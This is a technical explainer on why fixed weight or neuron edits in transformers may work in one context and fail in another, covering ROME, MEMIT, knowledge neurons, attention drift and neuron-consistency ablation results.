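# Why fixed neuron edits may fail in transformers

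## Neurons, attention and what a fixed edit changes

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes what a trained neural network outputs on a chosen topic without retraining the whole network. The usual motive is to avoid the expense of retraining a language model to correct a few facts, which may have been wrong to begin with or become outdated since its training text was collected. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work from 2020 on correcting a network's individual mistakes without changing its other behaviour. In language models, an edit usually targets a single fact, expressed as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Many experiments replace the object with a false one, such as Rome, because a model that then answers "Rome" is unlikely to have learned that answer from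 its training data.

Many of the best-known methods make a fixed edit, changing a few neurons or weights once so that the new values apply to every later input. But in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, attention computes anew for each input which earlier words influence which later ones. This affects both what reaches an edited neuron and what happens to its output in later layers. One can argue that a fixed edit will therefore work in one context and fail, or affect unrelated matters, in another. The strength of this argument depends on the details of how neurons and attention work.

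### One prompt through a transformer block

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for simplicity, let each word here be one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters that still serves as a standard test subject in this field, has 48 of them. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, and each part adds its output to the vector at every position:

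$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared pathway that every module reads from and writes back to.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. Within one head, the vector at "in" yields a query $q$, and the vector at each position up to and including "in" yields a key $k$ and a value. The matrices that make these conversions come from training and stay the same afterwards. The head compares the query with every key and passes the results through a softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive shares that sum to one (leaving out a scaling constant):

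$$\alpha_{i,p} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_p)}{\sum_{p' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{p'})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three positions and that "Tower" scores 2, "Eiffel" 1 and "located" 0. The attention weights $\alpha$ are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the values in those proportions, and a final matrix converts the mixture into a vector that is added to the residual stream at "in". Each weight depends on the scores of all the positions. If there were one more earlier token with a score of 2, the weight on "Tower" would drop to 0.40, although its own score would be the same.

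In GPT-type models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Tower" can therefore contain information from "The Eiffel" and any text before it, but not from "is located in", which comes later.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It is a set of neurons, usually several thousand per layer, and each neuron $n$ has an input vector $u_n$ and an output vector $v_n$. If $x_i$ is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, then

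$$m_i = \sum_n c_n(x_i)\, v_n, \qquad c_n(x_i) = \sigma(u_n \cdot x_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, in the plainest case one that sets negative numbers to zero. The number $c_n$ is the neuron's activation. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, set the layer out in this form and point out that the output vectors never change, so that the coefficients are all that differs from one case to the next. The more complete version in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also has bias terms, which are constants and make no difference to the argument.

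In GPT-2, each block's MLP receives the residual stream after that block's attention has added its output. GPT-J, another model common in editing studies, computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input includes attention output only from earlier blocks. In both models, the MLP activation at "Tower" depends on what attention has already added at that position.

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by one more matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get the highest probability. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-step account of how this happens. First, attention in the early layers gathers the subject's name into the vector at its last token, "Tower". MLPs in a range of early and middle layers then respond to that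 vector by adding stored facts about the subject. Finally, attention at the last position reads the enriched vector and carries the answer to "in".

### From key-value memories to locate-then-edit

The formulas for the MLP and attention are similar. In both, dot products yield weights, and the weights mix a set of vectors. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer observed in 2017 that the feed-forward block can be read as a memory of keys and values. On this reading, the key $u_n$ is the pattern that the neuron detects, and the value $v_n$ is what it contributes when it detects that pattern. These keys and values are separate from those of attention. They are learned constants, whereas attention computes its keys and values from the input text. The MLP's weights also need not sum to one, as attention's do.

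In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what such memories would contain. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every neuron. For example, passages for one first-layer neuron ended in "substitutes", and passages for one last-layer neuron were about television shows. The values, which are the neurons' output vectors, were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector most favoured matched the next word of its top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority.

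More importantly for editing, Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and that in at least 68% of examples the layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its individual neurons favoured. So the memories exist in some sense, but the model's answer combines hundreds of them. The 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly are also little evidence of what it contributes when it is only mildly active, which is presumably most of the time.

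*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for neurons tied to facts rather than patterns. It studied BERT, a smaller model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, the method raises one neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds at each step. Neurons that score highly on enough differently worded prompts for the same fact are called its knowledge neurons. There were 4.13 per fact on average, out of 36,864 neurons in the model. This average is only partly evidence of how compactly the model stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average lay between two and five. Later ablation studies have tested whether such neurons keep their role when the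 wording changes.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced factual recall to whole layers and token positions instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, ran each factual prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall a fact at the subject's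 last token.

These are averages, and individual cases vary. When Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location under three wordings, the peaks were in layers 16, 12 and 20.

Causal tracing and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editing method introduced with it, founded the locate-then-edit family of methods, which find where a fact seems to be stored and then change the weights there. ROME also changes the interpretation of layers as memories. Instead of assigning one key to each neuron, it treats a layer's entire vector of activations as the key, which the whole output matrix maps to a value. The edit key is the vector recorded at the subject's last token, and it is meant to identify the subject to the edited layer.

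### Kinds of fixed edit

The simplest fixed edit multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant. Multiplying by zero switches the neuron off, and multiplying by two doubles its contribution. When Dai and colleagues switched off their knowledge neurons, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31%. Another kind of fixed edit leaves the activation alone and changes the neuron's output vector. To update a fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons the same way. They also erased whole relations by setting 20 output vectors to zero. Erasing people's occupations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly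 it predicts text, by 128% on that relation and by 4% on others.

ROME changes more numbers, though still in one layer. It first records the edit key. It then finds, by search, a value, which is an output of that layer that would make the model predict "Rome" after the prompt. Last, it adds to the output matrix the smallest correction, in a suitable sense, that links the key to the value. The correction has rank one, so it can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on how closely the current activations match a fixed pattern. "A few neurons" is a poor description of this edit because it may slightly alter the output vector of every neuron in the layer.

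MEMIT, the method from the mass-editing paper, spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J, and can insert thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME makes the new link hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared error over all the links it stores. *CaseEdit* (2025) states the same problem with an explicit penalty on the size of the change.

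A newer variant, AlphaEdit, restricts the direction of the change so that the correction maps a chosen set of keys, those for knowledge that should be preserved, to zero. Such directions form what is called a null space. The layer's output for the protected keys then stays exactly the same, however large the correction is elsewhere. The guarantee also covers combinations of those keys, but no others.

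Gated interventions use a detector to check whether the input concerns the edited matter, and apply the change only if it does. SERAC, as Meng and colleagues describe it in the MEMIT paper, sends edited facts through a separate set of parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. A fixed edit to a neuron's output vector is also gated in a sense, because it has no effect on inputs where the neuron is inactive. But training shaped that gate for other purposes, and editing the output vector doesn't change which inputs activate the neuron.

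### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Three measures of an edit have become standard. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it, generalisation is whether it works on other phrasings of that prompt, and specificity is whether outputs that should not change stay the same. Mazzia and colleagues call these reliability, generality and locality.

Most of the studies of locate-then-edit methods use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published along with ROME. It has 21,919 records, each of which requests one false fact. A record they print in full moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

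| Measure | Example prompt | Answer that should be likelier after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Generalisation | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Specificity | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara |

A record normally holds two paraphrases and ten specificity prompts. The specificity prompts are about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. These probably lie close to the edited subject inside the model and are the most likely to change by accident. An edit passes a prompt if the model gives the right one of the two cities a higher probability than the other. This test is lenient because neither city has to be the model's first choice. The specificity prompts also don't test whether the edit changed anything else the model had stored about Gazi University.

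On 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL the percentages of passes were as follows.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing through knowledge neurons hardly worked here, though the comparison is a little unfair because the method was designed for BERT and was tested on GPT-2 XL with default settings. Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training on the new fact, added the fact but damaged neighbouring facts. ROME did well on all three measures.

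### A weak and a strong claim

The argument from attention can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the effect of a fixed edit varies with context. The strong claim is that no small fixed edit, meaning a change to a few neurons or a slight change to a few layers, can reliably correct a model's behaviour. A reliable correction holds across rewordings, different preceding text and related questions, and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

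The weak claim, that a neuron's effect depends on the input, follows from the architecture. A neuron's output vector is multiplied by an activation before it enters the residual stream, and both the activation and the extent to which later attention heads read the result vary with the input. Meng and colleagues allow for this in ROME by averaging the edit key over texts with random openings, because the state at the subject's last token varies with the text before it. Leaving out the averaging lowered the combined score on CounterFact only slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

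The strong claim does not follow. All the weights of a deployed model are normally fixed, and an unedited model can still say "Paris" under many wordings, so being fixed cannot be the only reason edits fail. If small edits fail, the reason must lie in their size, their location or how the method chose them. Variation in an edit's effect may also be harmless, since "Rome" only has to remain more likely than the alternatives. ROME's 96.4% on paraphrases seems to count against the strong claim, but only experiments can show whether that holds under harder tests. Failures in such tests would not necessarily involve attention, because an edit can also fail when the layer is badly chosen or the update is so large that it damages the model.

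## Theory: how context alters the effect of a fixed edit

Attention can alter the effect of a fixed edit in three ways. It changes the input to the edited neurons, it determines how much of their output reaches later positions, and it can carry the old answer to the end of the prompt by a route that bypasses the edit. All three follow from the formulas for a transformer block, and one can compute the first exactly for ROME.

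### What reaches the edited neurons

In the simplest case, an edit adds a vector $d$ to one neuron's output vector. This changes the MLP's output by $c_n(x)\,d$, where $c_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the current input. Suppose the neuron's input vector and the residual stream have a dot product of 1 before the block's attention adds its output. Suppose also that attention raises this to 2 in one context and lowers it to −1 in another. If the neuron sets negative numbers to zero, its activations are 2 and 0, so the edit adds $2d$ in the first context and nothing in the second.

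ROME changes a layer's whole output matrix $W$, so what matters is the layer's full vector of activations, the key. Meng and colleagues derive the change as a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the outputs stored for them. The new matrix $\hat W$ should disturb these pairs as little as possible while sending the edit key $k_*$ to the new value $v_*$:

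$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

They assume that the original $W$ is already the best fit without the constraint, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat WKK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, where $C = KK^T$, and therefore

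$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that cancels out. It measures how strongly neurons are active, individually and together, in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia.

To see what the edit does in another context, multiply the change by the key $k'$ that occurs there:

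$$\hat W k' - W k' = s(k')\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k') = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}$$

The strength $s$ is how far the edit pushes the layer's output along the edit's one direction, $v_* - Wk_*$, and it is 100% when $k' = k_*$. For example, if a layer has two neurons, the edit key is $(3,4)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix, the denominator is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The key $(4,1)$ then gives a strength of $(12+4)/25$, or 64%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a layer whose first neuron has four times the mean squared activation of the second.

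| Key in the new context | Strength, $C$ = identity | Strength, $C$ = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 100% | 100% |
| (4, 1) | 64% | 38% |
| (4, −3) | 0% | −49% |
| (5, 5) | 140% | 130% |

The strength depends on a key's length as well as its direction, so a longer key receives more of the edit. It can exceed 100% or be negative, in which case the edit pushes away from the new answer. The last column also shows the purpose of $C^{-1}$, which is to discount agreement in neurons that are often active. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves a more precise version: among updates that give the right output for the edit key, ROME's adds the least total variance to the layer's output, assuming that activations are normally distributed around zero. ROME is therefore designed to apply the edit at full strength to one key and as weakly as possible, on average, to the others,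 including some that belong to the same subject.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, define the same quantity and measure it across languages. They edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and computed the strength at the key that the translated prompt produced. In layer 20 it was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. An English edit is therefore very weak at the Hindi key, even though the fact is the same.

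Strength alone did not predict success, however. The new answer became likelier than the old one in 73% of German cases but only 51% of English ones, where the strength should be close to 1. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to make keys more alike across languages, the strength rose to 0.858 for German and 0.618 for Hindi. Success fell to 61% in German, stayed at about 50% in Hindi, and rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu. Their explanation is that the direction of the push is also wrong. If $r_1$ is the change that the English edit writes and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would write, the error has two parts:

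$$\frac{\|r_2 - s\,r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - s)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

Here $\gamma r_1$ is the part of $r_2$ that lies along $r_1$, and $r_2^{\perp}$ is the part perpendicular to it. Changing the edit's strength cannot remove the second term, and in layer 20 the length of $r_2^{\perp}$ was about 0.9 times that of $r_1$ in all four languages. This may overstate the problem, because each $r_2$ comes from its own numerical search, and two searches can end at quite different vectors that produce the same answer. Translation is also a more drastic change of context than a new sentence in front of an English prompt. Still, the decomposition shows a limit of any rank-one edit, which can vary the strength of the vector it adds but not its direction.

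MEMIT and AlphaEdit have strengths of the same kind. For a batch of edits with keys $K_1$, MEMIT's formula gives a list of strengths at $k'$, one for each edited fact:

$$K_1^T\,(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}k'$$

MEMIT minimizes squared error instead of imposing the new link exactly, so a single edit falls slightly short of full strength even at its own key. In the two-neuron example with the identity matrix, it reaches 25/26, or 96%. In a batch, each key also partly triggers the edits meant for other facts. Verma and colleagues found that the combined size of these unintended strengths was 4 to 5 times that of the intended ones for German and 8 to 20 times for the Indic languages. AlphaEdit first removes the part of $k'$ that lies in the protected directions, so only the remainder can trigger the edit.

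### Text before the subject and text after it

ROME averages its edit key because attention has already mixed earlier text into the residual stream at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, place the subject after each, and take the mean of the 50 keys as $k_*$. The strength is linear in $k'$, so its average over those 50 contexts is exactly 100%. The strength in any one context can still be well above or below 100%, and the average need not hold for contexts unlike the 50. In actual use, a name may follow pages of text, which a few random words represent poorly. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a normalised form of this similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 when long unrelated text came first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) links ROME's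 weaker generalisation in higher layers to drift in the subject's key.

In GPT-type models, words after the subject cannot change its key, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in the city of" produce the same key at "Tower" in every layer, so the edit acts there with the same strength. "Where would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?" can produce a different key because other words come before the name. The paraphrase in the CounterFact record about Gazi University can too, since the edit prompt has "The headquarters of" before the name and the paraphrase has nothing. If an edit works on one prompt and fails on another that differs only after the subject, the cause must lie in how the model uses the edited output or in other parts of the prompt, not in a changed key at the subject.

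In BERT, however, which Dai and colleagues edited, words on either side of the subject can change the activations. If a name occurs twice, the key at its second occurrence also depends on the words between the two. The edited matrix also operates at every position, so the words after the subject have their own keys, each with some strength. ROME's use of $C^{-1}$ should keep those strengths small on average.

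### How later heads read the edit

The edit acts at the subject, and later attention heads must carry its effect to the last position. How much a head copies depends on its attention weights, which the edit itself can change.

Suppose an attention head at the last position splits its attention between two tokens, the subject with a score of 1 and another token with a score of 2. The subject's share is $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or 27%. If the edit raises the subject's score to 3, its share becomes $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%. Raising a score by 2 always multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, but the gain in share depends on the number and scores of the other tokens. If there were twenty other tokens with a score of 2, the same edit would raise the subject's share only from 1.8% to 12%.

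An edit can raise the score because a head computes its attention keys from the residual stream, to which the edit has just added a vector. If $q$ is the query at the last position and $W_K$ the head's key matrix, the score changes by

$$\Delta = s(k')\; q\cdot W_K\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

leaving out normalisation and anything that intermediate layers do to the vector. The query depends on the words after the subject. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" give the same $s(k')$ but different queries, so the edit can attract a head in one prompt and repel it in the other.

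Such a shift affects more than the edited fact. When the share rises from 27% to 73%, the head copies nearly three times as much of everything it reads at "Tower", and the rival's contribution falls from 73% to 27%. If the rival is a word that indicates what the question is about, the model may answer less accurately. This is one way an edit could affect other questions about the same subject. Measurements on edited models have found such shifts, known as attention drift.

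ROME's search for $v_*$ takes some of this into account. It inserts a trial vector as the layer's output, runs the rest of the model with attention recomputed, and adjusts the vector until "Rome" becomes likely, so the search includes the vector's effect on later attention. But the random openings sample the text before the subject only thinly, and the search uses them with only one wording of the question after the subject. A second term in the objective discourages changes to the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", and the search uses no other continuations.

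Weak reading particularly harms the edit when the old answer also reaches the output by another route. By itself, weak reading doesn't favour the old answer. If the same heads had read "Paris" from the same position before the edit, a crowded context would have weakened "Paris" as much as it now weakens "Rome".

### Other routes to the old answer

Some of the old answer may survive in the edited layer itself. Suppose the layer gives the same old output, $v_o$, for the new context's key as for the edit key. After the edit its output is

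$$(1-s)\,v_o + s\,v_*$$

At full strength the new value completely replaces the old one, but at 64% over a third of the old value remains. Yan and colleagues therefore describe editing as adding to what the layer has stored instead of replacing it, and argue that the new value has to outweigh the old.

The remaining layers are probably a larger source. In causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once to obtain the averages that support their account. This suggests that a fact accumulates over many layers, and ROME edits only one of them. In some of their individual traces, the decisive token is also not the last one in the name. For "Windows Media Player", the model seems to recall the manufacturer at "Windows". For "Mitsubishi Electric", its recall of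 the Tokyo headquarters doesn't depend on "Electric". An edit at the last token leaves the information at the earlier token in place, and attention at the end of the prompt can read it directly.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can also supply the old answer. If the prompt has just mentioned Paris, later attention heads can copy it from there without the information passing through the edited layer. A prompt may also state the fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because the key in the second case belongs to Seattle.

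A single inequality can combine all of this. Yan and colleagues consider the case in which one attention layer connects the edited layer to the prediction. The new answer wins if the edit's push towards it exceeds the old answer's lead. Their condition leaves out the head's attention weight. With the weight $\alpha$ included, and counting only its effect on how much of the edit the head reads, the condition becomes

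$$\alpha\, s\, G > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" from all other sources and $G$ is the push that the edit would give if the head read only the subject and the edit had full strength. Take $G = 10$ as an illustration, with strengths and shares from the earlier examples:

| Context | Strength $s$ | Share $\alpha$ | Lead of "Paris" | Push to "Rome" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
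| As fitted | 100% | 73% | 3 | 7.3 | Rome by 4.3 |
| New text before the subject | 64% | 73% | 3 | 4.7 | Rome by 1.7 |
| The same, and a question that attracts less attention to the subject | 64% | 27% | 3 | 1.7 | Paris by 1.3 |
| New text before the subject that mentions Paris | 64% | 73% | 5 | 4.7 | Paris by 0.3 |

In the second row the edit has lost more than a third of its strength, but "Rome" still has 84% of the probability that the two cities share. The answer doesn't flip until the push falls below the lead. A method could allow for this by making $G$ larger, but Yan and colleagues point out that a larger value also has more effect at the keys of unrelated subjects. They derive a minimum similarity for keys that should trigger the edit and a maximum for keys that should not. If some paraphrases of the subject are less similar to the edit key than some unrelated names are, no choice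 of size satisfies both limits.

They acknowledge that the route through one attention layer is only the most direct one. In a real model, the edit also passes through later MLPs and many heads, some of which may counteract it. The inequality is much more useful for separating the causes of a failure than for predicting when one will occur.

### Context as a change of weights

The case against fixed edits seems to be supported by a more general result about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block with some context gives the same output as the block without that context but with slightly different MLP weights.

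The proof is short. Let $a$ be the attention output at the current token without the context and $a_C$ the output with it, and let $W_1$ be the first matrix of the MLP, the one that determines which neurons become active. Define

$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{W_1\,(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying by $a$ cancels the denominator, so $(W_1 + \Delta W_1)\,a = W_1a + W_1(a_C - a) = W_1a_C$. The neurons receive the same input as they would with the context present, and the rest of the MLP is unchanged. The change $\Delta W_1$ has rank one and doesn't affect vectors at right angles to $a$. Of all the matrices that produce this result, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. Real transformer blocks also add the attention output directly to the residual stream, so they need a second change, which adds $a_C - a$ to the MLP's final bias. The model never computes either change, and the two together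 describe a different calculation with the same result.

Both $a$ and $a_C$ depend on the current token, so $\Delta W_1$ does too, and one context corresponds to a different weight change at each token. The formula has the same form as ROME's with $C$ equal to the identity, so we can calculate how a change made for one token acts on another. A change made for $a = (3,4)$ has 64% of its strength at $(4,1)$ and none at $(4,-3)$, regardless of how the context would actually have affected those tokens.

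Dherin and colleagues checked the identity in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Other papers extend the result to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the text, every block, and the normalisation placement most current models use. Each position needs its own update. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers models such as Google's Gemma, whose MLPs have no bias terms and have two input matrices, one of which gates the other. In these models, the context corresponds to a rank-one change in each input matrix and a change in the scaling factors of the normalisation after the MLP. The paper also shows that such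 changes, worked out one layer at a time from the bottom up, can reproduce a context's effect on an entire model.

In a test on Gemma 3, Goldwaser and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, altered the weights to compensate, and obtained nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original model gave with the prompt. The changes were so specific that the researchers had to compute a new set of weights for each token of the forecast.

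The theorem does not imply that fixed edits fail, even though context amounts to a new weight change at every token and an edit is one weight change for all tokens. The theorem is an algebraic identity. For any nonzero vector and any desired output, some rank-one matrix makes up the difference, so the theorem holds for well-behaved models as much as for badly edited ones. It doesn't even depend on attention, because Dherin and colleagues prove it for any layer that combines a token with its context, including those of recurrent networks.

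The theorem treats context as an implicit change to the MLP's first matrix, while ROME edits the second. In an edited model, that implicit change alters $k'$, the activations that reach the second matrix. The strength formula already covers changes in $k'$, so the theorem doesn't reveal a new way for an edit to fail either. Dherin and colleagues suggest that rank-one edits act on the same mechanism a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The similarity between the formulas is weak evidence for this, because the smallest correction that sends one given vector to one given output always has rank one.

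### Fixed edits and local edits

Another problem with the argument from the theorem is that it applies equally to an unedited model, whose fixed weights work in many different contexts. They work because training adjusted them on many contexts and adjusted all layers together, including the attention parameters that determine how later heads use the outputs of earlier layers.

Dherin and colleagues tested whether one static weight change could replace a context at all tokens. They fitted the change by least squares to the exact changes for a set of sample queries. With very few samples, it worked on those queries but poorly on new ones. As the number of samples grew from 1 to 100, this gap closed, and the output on 100 unseen queries approached that of the model with the context in place. They concede that a single update probably cannot reproduce a context exactly in general, but an edit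 doesn't have to be exact. The experiment used a one-layer transformer on linear regression, so it shows that a fixed change can generalise, but not how many samples editing a fact in a language model would require.

The two-neuron example shows the same thing, along with a possible drawback. The strength of ROME's edit is the dot product of the new key with a fixed vector, which is $(3,4)/25$ in the example with the identity matrix. Suppose that $(4,1)$ is the key for the same subject in another context and should also receive the whole edit. The vector $(3,1)/13$ achieves this, since its dot product with both $(3,4)$ and $(4,1)$ is 1. The edit is still fixed and rank-one, and it now applies at full strength in both contexts. But $(4,-3)$, which used to receive none of the edit, now receives 69% of it. If that key belongs to another subject, the edit generalises better but is less specific.

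Two neurons are too few to avoid this. A layer with several thousand neurons can satisfy many more such requirements at once, provided that the keys that should trigger the edit are not mixtures of those that should not. Yan and colleagues derive stricter bounds because they assume that the edit detects its subject by similarity to one averaged key. An edit fitted to many keys has more freedom, but it can still distinguish only what a linear function of the activations can separate.

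The theory therefore suggests that small, local edits fitted on few contexts will be unreliable. An edit fitted on few contexts may be weak at keys unlike those in its sample, and it may work only for the wording used in the search. A local edit leaves the old answer in other layers and at other tokens, and cannot adjust the heads that read it. A small edit can fail when the context increases the old answer's lead. None of these weaknesses comes from applying the same weights to every input. If attention is the main cause of failure, edits should become more reliable when they are fitted to more varied text, both before and after the subject, or change more of the model. If such edits fail just as often, attention is probably not the main cause.

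## Ablation studies: does a neuron keep its role when the wording changes?

An ablation study removes one component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value, and measures how the output changes. It can test whether the edited neurons keep their role when a prompt is reworded. If attention changes the input to these neurons, they may matter less for a fact under one wording than under another, and an edit to them will not carry over to the new wording.

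The earliest results seemed to show that neurons keep their roles. When Dai and colleagues switched off a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT, the probability of the right answer fell by 29%, compared with 1.5% when they switched off neurons chosen only for being active. The knowledge neurons also responded more to the fact than to the names in it. Their average activation was 0.485 in web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 in texts selected only for containing the subject.

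However, the search for these neurons assumed that they keep their roles, because it accepted only neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact. Dai and colleagues treated a neuron that appeared under only one wording as a false positive that probably responded to grammar or vocabulary. The model may instead use different neurons for different wordings, in which case their procedure would have discarded the evidence. The 29% loss is also relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and might well remain the model's first choice.

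### How far the neurons overlap

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the assumption and measured the overlap. They used 27,610 facts from ParaRel, the collection of paraphrased prompts that Dai and colleagues had also used, and three models: GPT-2 and two open models from Meta, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each wording $i$ of a fact, they found the set $N_i$ of high-scoring neurons. The fact's consistency score is the share of all these neurons that turn up under more than one wording:

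$$CS = \frac{|\{n : n \in N_i \text{ for at least two wordings } i\}|}{|N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They also tried Otsu's method, a standard way to choose the cut-off that best separates the scores into two groups. They used Dai and colleagues' attribution method and two related ones so that the results wouldn't depend on a single method. The table shows the share of facts classed as inconsistent.

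| Model | Dai and colleagues' method, cut-off 0.1 | All three methods, cut-off 0.1 | All three methods, Otsu's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84% | 77% | 70% |

One fact with a low consistency score is that the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor. In GPT-2, following his name with "who has the position of" or "who holds the position of" gave quite different patterns of neurons. The two prompts are identical up to the end of the name, so their activations there are the same and the difference must arise at later tokens. The edit key at the subject can therefore be perfectly stable even when the consistency score is low. A low score is evidence against edits to knowledge neurons, but much weaker evidence against ROME.

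The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. In LLaMA3-8B, even the consistent facts had an average score of only 0.16 with Dai and colleagues' method, so about five in six of their neurons appeared under only one wording. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, so the cut-off separates facts with little overlap from facts with almost none. With a cut-off of 0.3, which Chen and colleagues used as an illustration, most facts in all three models would count as inconsistent.

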